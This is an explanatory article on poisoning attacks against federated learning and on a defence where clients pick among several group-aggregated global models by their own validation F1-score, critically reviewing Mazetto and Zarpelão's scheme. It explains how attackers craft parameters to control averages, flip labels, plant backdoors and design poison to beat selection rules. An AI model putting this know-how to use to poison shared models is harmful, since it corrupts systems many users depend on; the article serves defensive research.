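# Choosing the best global model on each client's own validation data as a defence against poisoning in federated learning

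## Federated learning, poisoning and held-out data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the copy's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model computes. A central server combines the copies into one model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the text people type and the photos they take are good training material but also private.

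In federated learning, the server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check what a client trained on, or whether the client trained at all. A client that sends harmful parameters can spoil the model that everyone else receives. This is called poisoning. Most defences have the server look for suspicious parameters. Another approach uses examples with known answers, which the clients have and the server usually lacks. A damaged model should do badly on these examples.

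### One round, and how one client can ruin it

Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current global model. Each client trains the model on its own examples by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss (a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are), and repeats this with the next batch, usually for several passes over the data. It then sends its new parameters back to the server. The server combines the parameters it receives into an aggregate, which becomes the global model for the next round.

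The standard rule for combining the clients' models is FedAvg (federated averaging), which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper. It is a weighted average in which a client with 600 examples counts twice as much as a client with 300. Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't always produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognising networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two was bad when they had started from different random parameters, but had a clearly lower loss than either network when they had started from the same ones. FedAvg provides this common start because every client in a round begins from the same global model. A scheme that lets clients begin from different models loses some of this benefit.

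Suppose three clients have equal amounts of data and train a toy model with two parameters. Two honest clients send (1.0, 2.0) and (1.2, 1.8). A third honest client would bring the average to about (1.1, 1.9), but an attacker in its place can send (−2.2, −3.8) and make the average (0, 0), cancelling what the other two learned. The attacker can produce any other average by multiplying the desired result by the number of clients and subtracting the sum of the honest vectors. To get (−5, 10), for example, it sends (−17.2, 26.2). Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that an attacker can control any weighted sum in this way if its own weight is not zero, however many honest clients there are. Producing an exact result requires knowing the honest vectors, but an attacker who has to guess them can still move the average a long way by sending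 a large enough vector.

### What attackers do, and what they control

The toy attacker wrote its parameters by hand, which is model poisoning. In data poisoning, the client trains as instructed, but on corrupted examples. The usual test case is label flipping. In *A Triad of Defenses to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mazetto and Zarpelão, 2026), for example, malicious clients relabel every handwritten digit as a 0. Model poisoning is at least as strong as data poisoning, since a client can directly send any parameters it could reach by training on bad data.

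Attacks also differ in aim. Untargeted poisoning tries to make the model unusable by lowering its overall accuracy. A backdoor makes the model err only on inputs the attacker chooses. In the typical case, as *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the model F gives the right label for a clean input X, F(X) = y, but gives the attacker's label when a trigger Δ is added, F(X + Δ) = y_t. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a photograph. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) separately lists attacks that target a few chosen inputs without a trigger. Here "backdoor" covers both kinds, since both leave the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs unchanged.

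Researchers usually assume a powerful attacker, who controls some of the clients, either by breaking into real devices or by enrolling fake ones, and can make them send anything. These are called Byzantine clients, a term from the older theory of fault-tolerant computing. Blanchard and colleagues let them see everyone else's vectors, know the server's rule and work together. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) also tried a weaker attacker who sees only the devices under its control. They limited both the stronger and the weaker attacker to less than half of the clients.

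Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is honest, and so do Sameera K. M. and colleagues. This is a large assumption, but it is hard to do without, because a dishonest server can send clients any model without needing to poison anything.

Researchers disagree about how many malicious clients a real system would face. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue for 1% to 10%, and object to experiments that place a fixed number of attackers in every round. If the server draws ten of 100 clients per round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. NIST also notes that untargeted attacks on federated models usually need a large share of the clients. The real poisoning incidents it lists, including those involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Gmail's spam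 filter, affected systems that kept learning from public input, none of them federated.

### Robust aggregation

The first defences against poisoning replaced the average with rules that malicious clients can't shift as easily. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, outputs one of the vectors it receives. Let n be the number of clients and f the number of malicious clients the server should withstand. For each vector, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and it keeps the vector with the smallest total. If it counted every distance, a few colluding clients could send remote vectors to shift the centre of the whole set, and one more could place its vector at the shifted centre and be selected. The median and the trimmed mean, also early rules, treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean discards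 a fixed number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. On the toy vectors, the median gives (1.0, 1.8), close to what the honest clients wanted. Krum's guarantee doesn't cover that example, because it requires 2f + 2 < n, which means at least five clients to withstand one attacker.

All these rules need an honest majority. If half the clients send vectors near one point and the other half send vectors near another, the server cannot tell from the vectors which group is honest. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule's error as the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest vectors. With n clients, f of them attackers, the worst-case error of any rule is unbounded unless n − 2f > 0, and even then it is at least f/(n − 2f). For 50 clients, this lower bound is 0.125 with five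 attackers, 2 with twenty and 12 with twenty-four, so protection becomes weak well before attackers make up half the clients.

The variance in that ratio is the other problem. If each client held a random sample of all the training examples, the loss on one client's data would on average equal the loss on everyone's. Such data are IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients have non-IID data. For example, one hospital sees mostly children, and one phone holds mostly pictures of dogs. Because their data differ, honest clients send vectors that point in different directions, which increases the variance and the error that a robust rule may make.

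Robust aggregation rules can fail by accepting malicious updates or by discarding honest ones. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (2023) compares several rules on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 20% of the clients malicious. Some rules accepted many more malicious updates when the data were non-IID. Others excluded the malicious updates but also discarded honest ones, so the aggregate drifted away from the honest average. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes a related problem with Krum, in which honest clients split into subgroups and an attack placed between them can be mistaken for the consensus. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) built attacks that exploit differences among honest clients. They also proposed a partial remedy, averaging the updates in small random buckets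 before applying the robust rule.

An attacker can do a lot of damage even when most clients are honest. In each round, Fang and colleagues computed the malicious parameters that would push the aggregate furthest in the opposite direction to the one it would otherwise have taken. Against Krum, this raised the error rate on the MNIST set of handwritten digits from 0.11 to 0.75. They then tried a defence similar to the one discussed in later sections, in which the server tests the clients' models on its own validation set and discards those that increase the error rate or the loss most. The loss-based version stopped the attacks tailored to the trimmed mean but not those tailored to Krum.

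Newer papers use Krum, the median and the trimmed mean mainly as baselines or building blocks. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, describe the work that followed these methods as an arms race. They propose keeping the median or the trimmed mean and adding copies of the client update that lies furthest from the extremes. Many competing defences need extra data or assumptions. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, relax the limit on malicious clients but require the server to have a small vetted dataset. GShield learns what honest updates look like during opening rounds that are assumed to be free of attacks. Theory is also still catching up. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that MultiKrum, a popular variant that averages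 several of Krum's best-scoring vectors, is robust.

All fourteen deployed platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer FedAvg, but only three offer any robust aggregation rule. It is unclear whether this is reckless. In their tests with random participation and dissimilar clients, backdoors that had seemed nearly unstoppable in idealised experiments worked only erratically. On one tabular dataset, one attack kept working and three stayed weak, but several attacks still succeeded on images and text. Chen and colleagues published no such results for untargeted attacks, so their general claim that research overstates the danger has firm support only for backdoors.

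### Held-out data and scores

A vetted dataset at the server would solve many of these problems, but Fang and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that the server rarely knows what the clients' data look like, and that collecting samples from clients would defeat the purpose of federated learning. The clients already have suitable data and can set some aside for validation.

Developers usually split their labelled examples into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set, on which they choose between models, and a test set, which they leave alone until the end. A model can memorise its training examples, so its score on them can overstate its performance. The chosen model's validation score is also likely to be partly luck, so the final estimate needs a third set. In a federated system, each client can make the same split privately. Mazetto and Zarpelão divided MNIST into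 50,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images and spread these evenly over the clients, so that with 50 clients each had 200 images for validation. Their other dataset, motion-sensor readings from 30 volunteers, has 10,299 records, of which a tenth went to validation, or about 34 per client.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of examples the model gets right. Loss is more detailed because it also reflects the model's confidence. A common form is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A correct answer given with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.01 and one given with 51% confidence has a loss of 0.67, but accuracy counts the two alike. Accuracy is also misleading when one class is rare. If 10 patients in 100 have a disease, a model that never diagnoses it is 90% accurate.

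The F1-score exposes such a model. Precision is the share of the model's positive diagnoses that are right, recall is the share of the sick patients it finds, and F1 combines them as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts true positives, FP false positives and FN false negatives. The model that never diagnoses anyone scores 0. One that finds six of the ten sick patients and raises two false alarms has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.67. With several classes, the counts can be pooled over all of them, as Mazetto and Zarpelão do in reporting their overall results. Each mistake is then a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so the pooled F1 equals accuracy and can hide a model's failure on rare classes, as accuracy can.

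Scores like these may catch poisoning. According to NIST, untargeted attacks usually do enough damage to noticeably lower a model's accuracy, precision, recall or F1 score.

### The defence and its premises

The server produces several candidate models, each an aggregate of a different group of clients, and sends all of them to every client. Each client scores the candidates on its local validation set and adopts the one that does best, a rule that goes by the name of local selection in what follows. Mazetto and Zarpelão's three-part scheme adds random grouping and a majority vote at prediction time. The case for local selection rests on six premises:

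1. Among the candidates there is a clean one, to which no malicious client has contributed, either directly or through earlier rounds.
2. A score on a small local validation set can tell that clean candidate from a poisoned one.
3. The score stays reliable when the client uses the same validation examples round after round.
4. The client's own data represent the inputs that its model will have to handle.
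5. The poison does its damage on clean data, where validation can detect it.
6. Malicious clients, who also get to choose, score and vote, cannot spoil the choice for the honest ones.

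## How a client chooses among several global models

Mazetto and Zarpelão's three-part scheme uses local selection only during training, to decide which candidate each client trains further. They presented the scheme at a Brazilian security symposium in 2024. In Mazetto's 2025 master's thesis, they extended it to another attack and to predicting numbers. The *Journal of the Brazilian Computer Society* published the current version in March 2026.

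*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had already used grouping and voting. Its server trains a separate model for each group of clients and takes a majority vote among these models. The groups exchange nothing during training, whereas local selection lets a client adopt another group's model.

### From random groups to a final vote

Before training begins, the server randomly draws N groups of k clients from the n clients and keeps these groups until training ends. Groups may overlap. Each client has a k/n probability of being in any given group, so its probability of being in none is (1 − k/n)^N. For 50 clients and 15 groups of three, a setting that Mazetto and Zarpelão use often, this is 0.94^15, or about 0.40. About 20 of the 50 clients therefore train in every round without ever affecting a candidate, while about 11 belong to more than one group. With 35 groups of five, only about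 one of the 50 clients is in no group.

All clients start from the same randomly initialised model. Each round then has five steps:

1. Every client trains its local model on its own training data and uploads the result once, however many groups it belongs to.
2. The server combines the models of each group's members into one aggregate. Mazetto and Zarpelão use FedAvg for this, but another aggregation rule would also work.
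3. The server sends all N aggregates, which are the candidates, to all n clients.
4. Each client computes the F1-score of every candidate on its local validation set.
5. Each client adopts the candidate with the highest score as its new local model, which it trains in the next round.

In steps 4 and 5, the client sets its best score to −∞ and goes through the candidates in order. Whenever a candidate scores strictly higher than the best so far, the client records the new score and keeps that candidate. If G_1, …, G_N are the candidates and V_i is client i's validation set, the client ends up with the G_j that has the largest F1(G_j, V_i).

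This loop has no minimum score, and the client does not compare the candidates with the model it has just trained. If every candidate is poisoned, the client adopts the least bad one and may give up a better model of its own. When candidates tie, the client picks the first. Ties should be common on HAR, the motion-sensor data, because each client validates on only about 34 records, so one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 percentage points.

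Training ends with a selection, after which the server aggregates the clients' local models by group once more and sends the N results to every client. To classify an input, a client runs all N models on it and takes the most common label, choosing at random if there is a tie. For numerical predictions, Mazetto and Zarpelão replace the F1-score with the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and true values. They also replace the vote with an average that gives more weight to models with smaller validation errors.

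### One round with five clients

To illustrate the grouping, Mazetto and Zarpelão use five clients and three groups of two. Clients 1 and 4 produce candidate A, clients 3 and 5 produce B, and clients 2 and 4 produce C. Suppose that client 5 is malicious and that the four honest clients get the following F1-scores, which are invented for this example:

| Client | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Adopts |
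|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.80 | A |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.83 | C |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.81 | A |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.85 | A |

A and C tie for client 3, which takes A because it comes first. In the next round, clients 1, 3 and 4 train A, and client 2 trains C. The new candidate A is an average of two models that started from the same parameters, which is when averaging works best. The new candidate C averages a model that started from the old C with one that started from the old A, so it may be somewhat worse.

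The new candidate B is poisoned again because client 5 is still in that group. Client 3 starts every round from a good model, but its training is wasted because it contributes only to candidate B, which no honest client adopts. The scheme protects honest clients that share a group with an attacker, but the other honest clients gain nothing from the protected clients' data.

If client 4 is malicious instead, a single attacker poisons both A and C. Local selection can still work if the honest clients recognise B as the best candidate, because it needs only one good model. The vote fails if A and C both classify a handwritten 7 as a 0, since the correct label must get more votes than any wrong one, even though B alone would have given every honest client the right answer.

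### Results on digits and motion sensors

Mazetto and Zarpelão tested the scheme in simulations with MNIST and HAR. They spread the MNIST digits evenly over 50 clients, with 15, 25 or 35 groups, and over 30 clients, with 15 groups. For HAR, they used 30 clients, one for each volunteer, with 9, 15 or 21 groups. The groups had three or five members. They trained a small convolutional network on the digits and a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units on HAR's sensor readings.

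The malicious clients used one of four attacks. In the label-flipping attack, they used 0 as the false label on MNIST and "walking" on HAR. In the same-value attack, they set every parameter of their model to zero. In the Gaussian-noise attack, they added to each parameter a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the gradient-scaling attack, they multiplied each element of their gradients by a random number between 0.5 and 1.

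The main comparison was with plain FedAvg, which has no defence. The table gives the overall F1-scores on MNIST with 50 clients and on HAR.

| Attack | MNIST, plain FedAvg | MNIST, three-part scheme | HAR, three-part scheme against plain FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Below 0.8 with more than 20% malicious | Above 0.8 even with 90% malicious | Same F1 with about 20% to 33% more malicious clients |
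| Same value | Below 0.8 with more than 20% malicious | Above 0.8 even with 90% malicious | Above 0.8 up to 50% malicious, against 10% |
| Gaussian noise | About 0.6 with 10% malicious | 0.9 up to 70% malicious | Same F1 with 20% to 55% more malicious clients |
| Gradient scaling | Above 0.8 up to 50% malicious | Above 0.9 even with 90% malicious | Same F1 with 10% to 53% more malicious clients |

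The overall F1 equals accuracy here, so a score of 0.8 on MNIST means the system misclassifies one digit in five. That is poor for such an easy dataset, though far better than a model that has stopped working. For HAR, Mazetto and Zarpelão had reported a somewhat higher limit in 2024, with an F1 above 0.8 when two thirds of the clients were malicious.

Gaussian noise is hardly subtle, although Mazetto and Zarpelão describe it and gradient scaling as the subtler attacks. The parameters of a trained network are usually much smaller than 1, so noise of this size overwhelms them, and a tenth of the clients was enough to bring plain FedAvg down to 0.6. Gradient scaling is subtle but weak, because a client that shrinks each element of its gradient by a quarter on average still moves the model in roughly the right direction. The scheme's high score with 90% of clients doing this is therefore not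 very informative.

The thesis also tests a subtler attack called Little Is Enough (LIE). Malicious clients use the mean and standard deviation of honest models to shift their parameters only slightly, so that their models pass rules that reject extreme values. On HAR, Mazetto and Zarpelão's scheme kept the F1 above 0.9 with 10 to 15 malicious clients out of 30, while plain FedAvg stayed above 0.8 only with two or fewer. The gain was smaller on MNIST, where the scheme kept the F1 above 0.9 with 5 to 10 more malicious clients than the baseline.

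Mazetto and Zarpelão also compared the scheme, using groups of three, with Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. On MNIST, under label flipping and the same-value attack, the scheme kept the F1 above 0.8 with up to 90% malicious clients, compared with 20% for the other rules. Under Gaussian noise and gradient scaling, it was only marginally better. On HAR, the scheme kept the F1 above 0.8 with about 20% more malicious clients than the other rules under three of the attacks. Under the same-value attack, it kept the F1 above 0.7 with 90% malicious clients, compared with about 20% for the other rules. In the thesis, under LIE, it kept the F1 above 0.95 with 60% malicious clients, compared with 30% for the others.

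The robust rules all need an honest majority, so their failure with 90% malicious clients is expected. Their failure just above 20% is harder to understand. On MNIST the clients had similar data, so the median and Krum should have withstood a considerably larger minority sending all zeros. Mazetto and Zarpelão don't explain why the rules did so badly.

### Why the scheme seems to survive 90% malicious clients

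The scheme's own results with 90% of clients malicious are also puzzling. If 45 of 50 clients are malicious, the probability that a random group of three has no honest member is (45 × 44 × 43) / (50 × 49 × 48), or 0.72. That would be about 11 of the 15 groups, and a group with only honest members would be very unlikely. Under label flipping, those 11 groups train only on images labelled 0, so their models should predict 0 for nearly everything. The vote should then also return 0 for nearly every image and be right about one time in ten, but Mazetto and Zarpelão report an F1 above 0.8.

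The order of the steps may explain this. Training ends with each client adopting a candidate as its local model, and the server aggregates these local models once more before the vote. If the simulated malicious clients also adopted the best candidate and uploaded it unchanged, the N final models would all be averages of good candidates and would contain little poison when the vote took place. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When the malicious clients deliberately adopted the worst candidate, performance held only until about half the clients were malicious.

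A real attacker would have no reason to behave honestly in the last step. If this explanation is right, the 90% figures overstate what the scheme can withstand. The comparison with Krum and the median is also unfair, because those methods have no such step. The results with a smaller share of malicious clients are easier to believe, because honest clients have better candidates to choose from and more of the final models come from groups with honest members.

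The number of groups made almost no difference to the results. Performance began to fall at about the same share of malicious clients with 15, 25 or 35 groups. The only clear exception was Gaussian noise on HAR, where nine groups gave a different result from 15 or 21. Mazetto and Zarpelão conclude that one can use the smallest number to save computation. The finding is odd, since if the defence works because at least one group is likely to be clean, more groups should help.

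Group size mattered only on HAR, where groups of three did better than groups of five. A smaller group is less likely to include an attacker, and Mazetto and Zarpelão add that HAR clients differ more from one another, which gives each attacker more influence. In their 2024 experiments on MNIST, performance began to fall slightly earlier with fewer clients, when 80% of clients were malicious in a federation of 30 and about 90% in a federation of 50.

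### What selection contributes

To separate the effects of the scheme's parts, Mazetto and Zarpelão ran two reduced versions of it. The first kept the groups and local selection but dropped the vote, so each client made predictions with its best-scoring candidate. The second kept the groups and the vote but dropped selection, so each client continued with its own group's model, or with a random one of its groups' models if it belonged to several. Selection can't run without groups, because there would be only one model to choose from.

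The full scheme beat both reduced versions under every attack on MNIST and HAR. With 15 groups of three on MNIST, its F1 stayed above 0.82 with 90% malicious clients under label flipping, the same-value attack and gradient scaling, and above 0.85 with 70% malicious under Gaussian noise. So for classification, selection alone protects less than the full scheme. However, if malicious clients did leave the final models mostly unpoisoned, the vote drew on unusually good models in these experiments, and its advantage over selection may be smaller against a real attacker.

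The thesis reports a different result for numerical prediction. Mazetto and Zarpelão divided several months of hourly readings from an air-quality station among ten clients, which formed eight groups of two. Groups with selection usually did better than the full scheme. The full scheme did better only under Gaussian noise with more than three malicious clients, and the two performed about equally under LIE. Groups with weighted averaging but no selection did worst throughout.

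Averaging can do harm when each model's weight is the inverse of its validation error, scaled so that the weights add up to one. Suppose that two of eight candidates have an error of 0.1 and the other six are poisoned and always predict 1.0 too high. Before scaling, each good candidate has a weight of 10 and each poisoned one a weight of 1, so the six poisoned candidates have 6/26 of the total weight, or 23%. They make the average prediction 0.23 too high, which is more than twice the error of either good candidate. A client that uses only its best candidate gives the poisoned ones no weight and so avoids this error.

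On the air-quality data, even the full scheme had no clear advantage over plain FedAvg under label flipping or gradient scaling. It did better under Gaussian noise and under the same-value attack, where its error stayed close to zero with up to half the clients malicious. Krum was slightly better than the scheme under Gaussian noise. Its error stayed low with up to eight out of ten clients malicious, compared with seven for the scheme.

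Selection may help for reasons other than filtering out poison. Without selection, each group of three MNIST clients trains its model on only 3,000 images and learns nothing from other groups. With selection, good models spread between groups and train on more data, which should raise accuracy even without an attack. Cao and colleagues, who keep their groups separate, found that dividing the same clients into more and smaller groups lowered accuracy when there was no attack, because each model then learned from fewer clients. Having clients adopt a random candidate would show how much of the gain comes from this mixing, but Mazetto and Zarpelão did not test this.

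### What the experiments leave out

All the attacks were untargeted. Mazetto and Zarpelão state in the thesis that they did not test backdoors or other targeted attacks. They expect selection to work because the attacks they studied lower a model's performance and should therefore lower a poisoned candidate's F1-score, but this reasoning doesn't cover backdoors.

None of the attackers adapted its model to the selection rule. An attacker who knows the rule could try to make a harmful candidate score slightly higher than the clean ones, or could limit the damage to what a small validation set is unlikely to detect. LIE comes closest, but it is designed to get past rules that compare parameters. The experiments with malicious selection changed which candidate the attackers adopted, but did not test poison designed to make honest clients select it.

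Mazetto and Zarpelão used small networks and only easy datasets, including MNIST and HAR. Cao and colleagues tested groups with voting on those two datasets, but also on the photographs of CIFAR-10 and on next-word prediction for 80,000 Reddit users. In 2024 Mazetto and Zarpelão left non-IID data to future work. HAR is partly non-IID, since each volunteer moves differently, but all 30 performed the same six activities.

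The scheme as described also has every client take part in every round, rather than a random sample. In practice, phones drop out, and if two members of a fixed group of three are offline, the group's candidate is just the third member's model.

Mazetto and Zarpelão acknowledge that the scheme cannot distinguish malicious clients from honest ones with poor data. A candidate may score badly because a client in its group has a faulty sensor or unusual examples. Clients then reject the candidate, which discards the contributions of everyone in that group. They also warn that malicious clients spread strategically across the groups can poison many candidates at once.

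### Running cost

In each round of the three-part scheme, a client uploads one model, as in plain FedAvg, but downloads N models instead of one and runs N validation passes instead of at most one. The table compares the communication and computation required for 50 clients and 15 groups of three, assuming that every client takes part in plain FedAvg too. The middle column shows the method of Cao and colleagues, in which a client trains a separate model for each group it belongs to, or kN/n models on average.

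| Cost per client | Plain FedAvg | Groups and voting | Three-part scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads per round | 1 | 0.9 on average | 15 |
| Uploads per round | 1 | 0.9 on average | 1 |
| Validation passes per round | 1 at most | None needed | 15 |
| Models run for each prediction | 1 | 15 | 15 |

The server must therefore send 750 models per round instead of 50. Cao and colleagues point out that groups with voting need not put more load on clients than ordinary federated training, given a suitable number of groups and rounds. Local selection loses this advantage because every client must receive every candidate model in every round.

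The downloads in the experiments were modest. The HAR network has 211,206 parameters, or about 0.84 megabytes at four bytes each. With 21 groups, a client downloads about 18 megabytes per round and 355 megabytes over the 20 rounds, compared with 17 megabytes over the same 20 rounds for plain FedAvg. A network with 100 million parameters would take up 400 megabytes, so 15 candidates would come to 6 gigabytes per client per round, which few phone users would accept.

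The computing time for validation is less of a problem. An MNIST client with 200 validation images and 15 candidate models makes 3,000 predictions per round. It also trains on 1,000 images, with 100 passes over them if the reported number of passes is per round. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as a prediction, so validation adds about 1% to the client's computation. With five training passes per round, it would add 20%.

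After training, the client has to store all N models and run each of them for every prediction. Without the vote, it would need only its best candidate. Mazetto and Zarpelão acknowledge in the thesis that the scheme needs more computation and may not scale well, but they did not measure how much computation, communication or storage it requires.

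## Whether a clean candidate exists

Each client can only choose from the candidates it receives, so the defence needs at least one group with no malicious clients. In the three-part scheme, this depends on chance. The random groups never change, so if every group contains a malicious client, no round has a clean candidate.

### The chance of a clean group

Suppose that m of the n clients are malicious and that the server draws a group of k clients uniformly at random. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the group, and C(n − m, k) of them include only honest clients. A group is therefore clean with probability q = C(n − m, k) / C(n, k), and at least one of N independently drawn groups is clean with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N.

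With 50 clients, 25 of them malicious, and groups of three, the probability q that a group is clean is 2,300/19,600, or about 12%. The chance that at least one of 15 groups is clean is then 1 − 0.883^15, or 85%. With 45 malicious clients, only ten of the 19,600 possible groups are clean, and the chance that 15 groups include one is under 1%.

The article by Mazetto and Zarpelão gives a second rule, under which each client joins each group independently with probability k/n, so group sizes vary around k. A group has no malicious member with probability (1 − k/n)^m, but this includes empty groups, which occur with probability (1 − k/n)^n. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the chance that a group is clean and not empty, q = (1 − k/n)^m − (1 − k/n)^n. The table shows the chance of at least one clean group among 15 for a federation of 50 clients.

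| Malicious clients | Exactly three per group | Exactly five per group | Three per group on average, independent inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 99% |
| 25 | 85% | 32% | 94% |
| 30 | 59% | 10% | 83% |
| 35 | 30% | 2% | 66% |
| 40 | 9% | 0.2% | 45% |
| 45 | 0.8% | Under 0.1% | 22% |

Independent inclusion does better because it produces some groups with only one or two members, but this advantage is limited. With 45 malicious clients, nearly nine in ten of the clean groups consist of a single honest client, whose candidate has learned from only 1,000 MNIST images.

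Mazetto and Zarpelão write that grouping leaves "a high chance of retaining uncompromised groups" unless the vast majority of clients are malicious. For groups of three, that is fair until about half the clients are malicious. Beyond that, the number of groups needed to keep the chance high grows quickly. A 99% chance of at least one clean group requires 37 groups when half the clients are malicious and about 9,000 when 90% are.

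These figures also assume that the attacker controls a random set of clients. Fifteen random malicious clients leave five of the 15 groups clean on average. An attacker who learns the groups first and then chooses which clients to compromise can spoil all 15 groups with at most 15 clients, and with fewer if some clients belong to several groups. If the groups are disjoint, m malicious clients can spoil at most m groups, so m + 1 groups always include a clean one.

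### The results with 90% malicious clients

Mazetto and Zarpelão report F1-scores above 0.8 with 45 malicious clients out of 50. These scores can't come from clean candidates, at least not with groups of exactly three. They can't come from an honest vote either, since about 11 of the 15 groups have no honest member. What follows is inferred from the published description, because the article and the thesis don't give scores for individual candidates.

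A candidate may be useful even if it isn't clean. With 45 malicious clients, there is a 99% chance that at least one group of three has an honest member. The quality of the best candidate then depends on how much damage the other two members do, which differs between attacks.

The same-value attack may have surprisingly little effect. If one honest client sends parameters w and two malicious clients send zeros, the average is w/3. Many networks, including the one used for HAR, apply the ReLU function between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones. Without biases, the constants added in each layer, dividing all the weights of such a network by three would shrink its outputs but not change which is largest, so the predicted label would stay the same. Biases can change the label because dividing all the parameters by three alters their relative influence. In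 a network with two hidden layers, the output biases count nine times as much relative to the rest.

However, by the same argument, plain FedAvg should also withstand zero models, since 20 of them among 50 only multiply the honest average by 0.6. In the experiments, FedAvg fell below 0.8 once more than 20% of clients were malicious. The biases or the repeated shrinking must therefore do real harm, and rescaling is at best part of the explanation.

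Averaging a group that mixes honest and label-flipping clients may also produce a usable model. A client whose labels are all 0 can fit them with a small change to its parameters, after which its gradients shrink. An honest client has more to learn, so its parameters probably move further from the common starting point, and the average may keep a good part of what it learned.

With Gaussian noise, one noisy client in a group of three adds noise with a standard deviation of 1/3 to every parameter of the candidate. Five noisy clients among 50 added noise with a standard deviation of only √5/50, or 0.045, to the plain FedAvg average, and that lowered its F1 to about 0.6. A group with even one noisy client should therefore be useless, so selection needs a clean group. The scheme still kept an F1 of 0.9 with 35 malicious clients, although 15 groups of exactly three would include a clean one only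 30% of the time. If each client joins each group independently, the chance rises to 66%, which fits the result better and suggests that the simulation used that rule. Mazetto and Zarpelão don't say how many random draws of the groups they used for each result, so a lucky draw is also possible.

None of this shows that the vote works as a defence. The most likely explanation for its success is still that malicious clients adopted good candidates at the end and passed them on without poisoning them. This is nearly certain for label flipping in the thesis, because Mazetto and Zarpelão implement the attack by changing the training data, and no training takes place between the last selection and the last aggregation. Label flippers therefore have no opportunity to poison the models used in the vote.

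In the same-value attack, as the thesis describes it, malicious clients replace their parameters when they send a model to the server. If they also did this before the last aggregation, most of the voting models would be all zeros and give every image the same label. The reported F1 is possible only if the simulation left the attack out of that last upload or the code differs from the description in some other way. A rerun in which malicious clients attack the last upload would show which explanation is right.

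According to Mazetto and Zarpelão, the scheme relies on most of the global models being trustworthy, which is a much stricter condition than the headline results suggest. With groups of exactly three clients, a group is more likely than not to be clean only if no more than about ten of the 50 clients are malicious. They also argue that the vote is safe while fewer than half the clients are malicious, but an honest majority of clients doesn't imply a clean majority of groups. With 24 malicious clients, only two of the 15 groups would be clean on average.

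### How adoption links the groups

A group without malicious members produces a clean candidate in the first round. In later rounds, its members may start from other groups' models, some of which may be poisoned. If "clean" means that no attacker has ever contributed to the model, the probabilities in the table are upper limits after the first round.

Mazetto and Zarpelão expect adoption to make poison disappear over time, because clients keep rejecting the damaged candidates. This is right for the models that honest clients hold. An honest client that picks a bad candidate by mistake can pick a better one in the next round, and its group recovers with it. A group with a persistent attacker doesn't recover, because the attacker poisons it again every round, but adoption stops the damage from building up. Suppose an attacker in a group of three adds a small shift d to its model in every round,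 which moves the group's candidate by d/3. If the groups never exchange models, each round begins from the previous shifted candidate, and after ten rounds the candidate may have shifted by 10d/3, unless honest training pulls it back. If the two honest members return to a clean candidate each round, the shift stays at about d/3.

All of this depends on clients noticing the damage. Suppose one of 15 candidates carries a poison that doesn't affect any score, and clients choose at random, so each takes the poisoned candidate with probability 1/15. In the next round, a group of three clients has a 1 − (14/15)³, or 19%, chance of including at least one that started from it. If the attacker then stops and clients keep choosing at random, the share of candidates with some poisoned ancestry rises to 46%, 84% and 99.6% over the next three rounds, leaving almost none that are strictly clean. However,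 averaging dilutes the poison as it spreads, so a trace in every candidate may be harmless.

Poison can also reach every candidate in a single round, without being diluted. If the poisoned candidate scores slightly higher than the others on every client's validation set, all 50 clients adopt it, and every candidate in the next round descends from it. An attacker who belongs to one group has then affected all 15. In the grouping method of Cao and colleagues, an attacker can affect only the groups it belongs to. Local selection gives up this protection so that good models can spread between groups.

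Poison spreads even more easily when there is no selection. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied networks without a server, in which each participant (node) averages its own model with those of its neighbours. They showed that one malicious node can add any vector to the model of a distant node. For each node on the path, up to and including the target, the attacker multiplies the vector by that node's number of neighbours plus one. It then sends the result once. If the target is three steps away and every node on the path has four neighbours, the factor is 5³, or 125, and the shift arrives after three rounds. The calculation follows a single path and ignores how honest training would react, but it shows that distance from an attacker does not protect a node.

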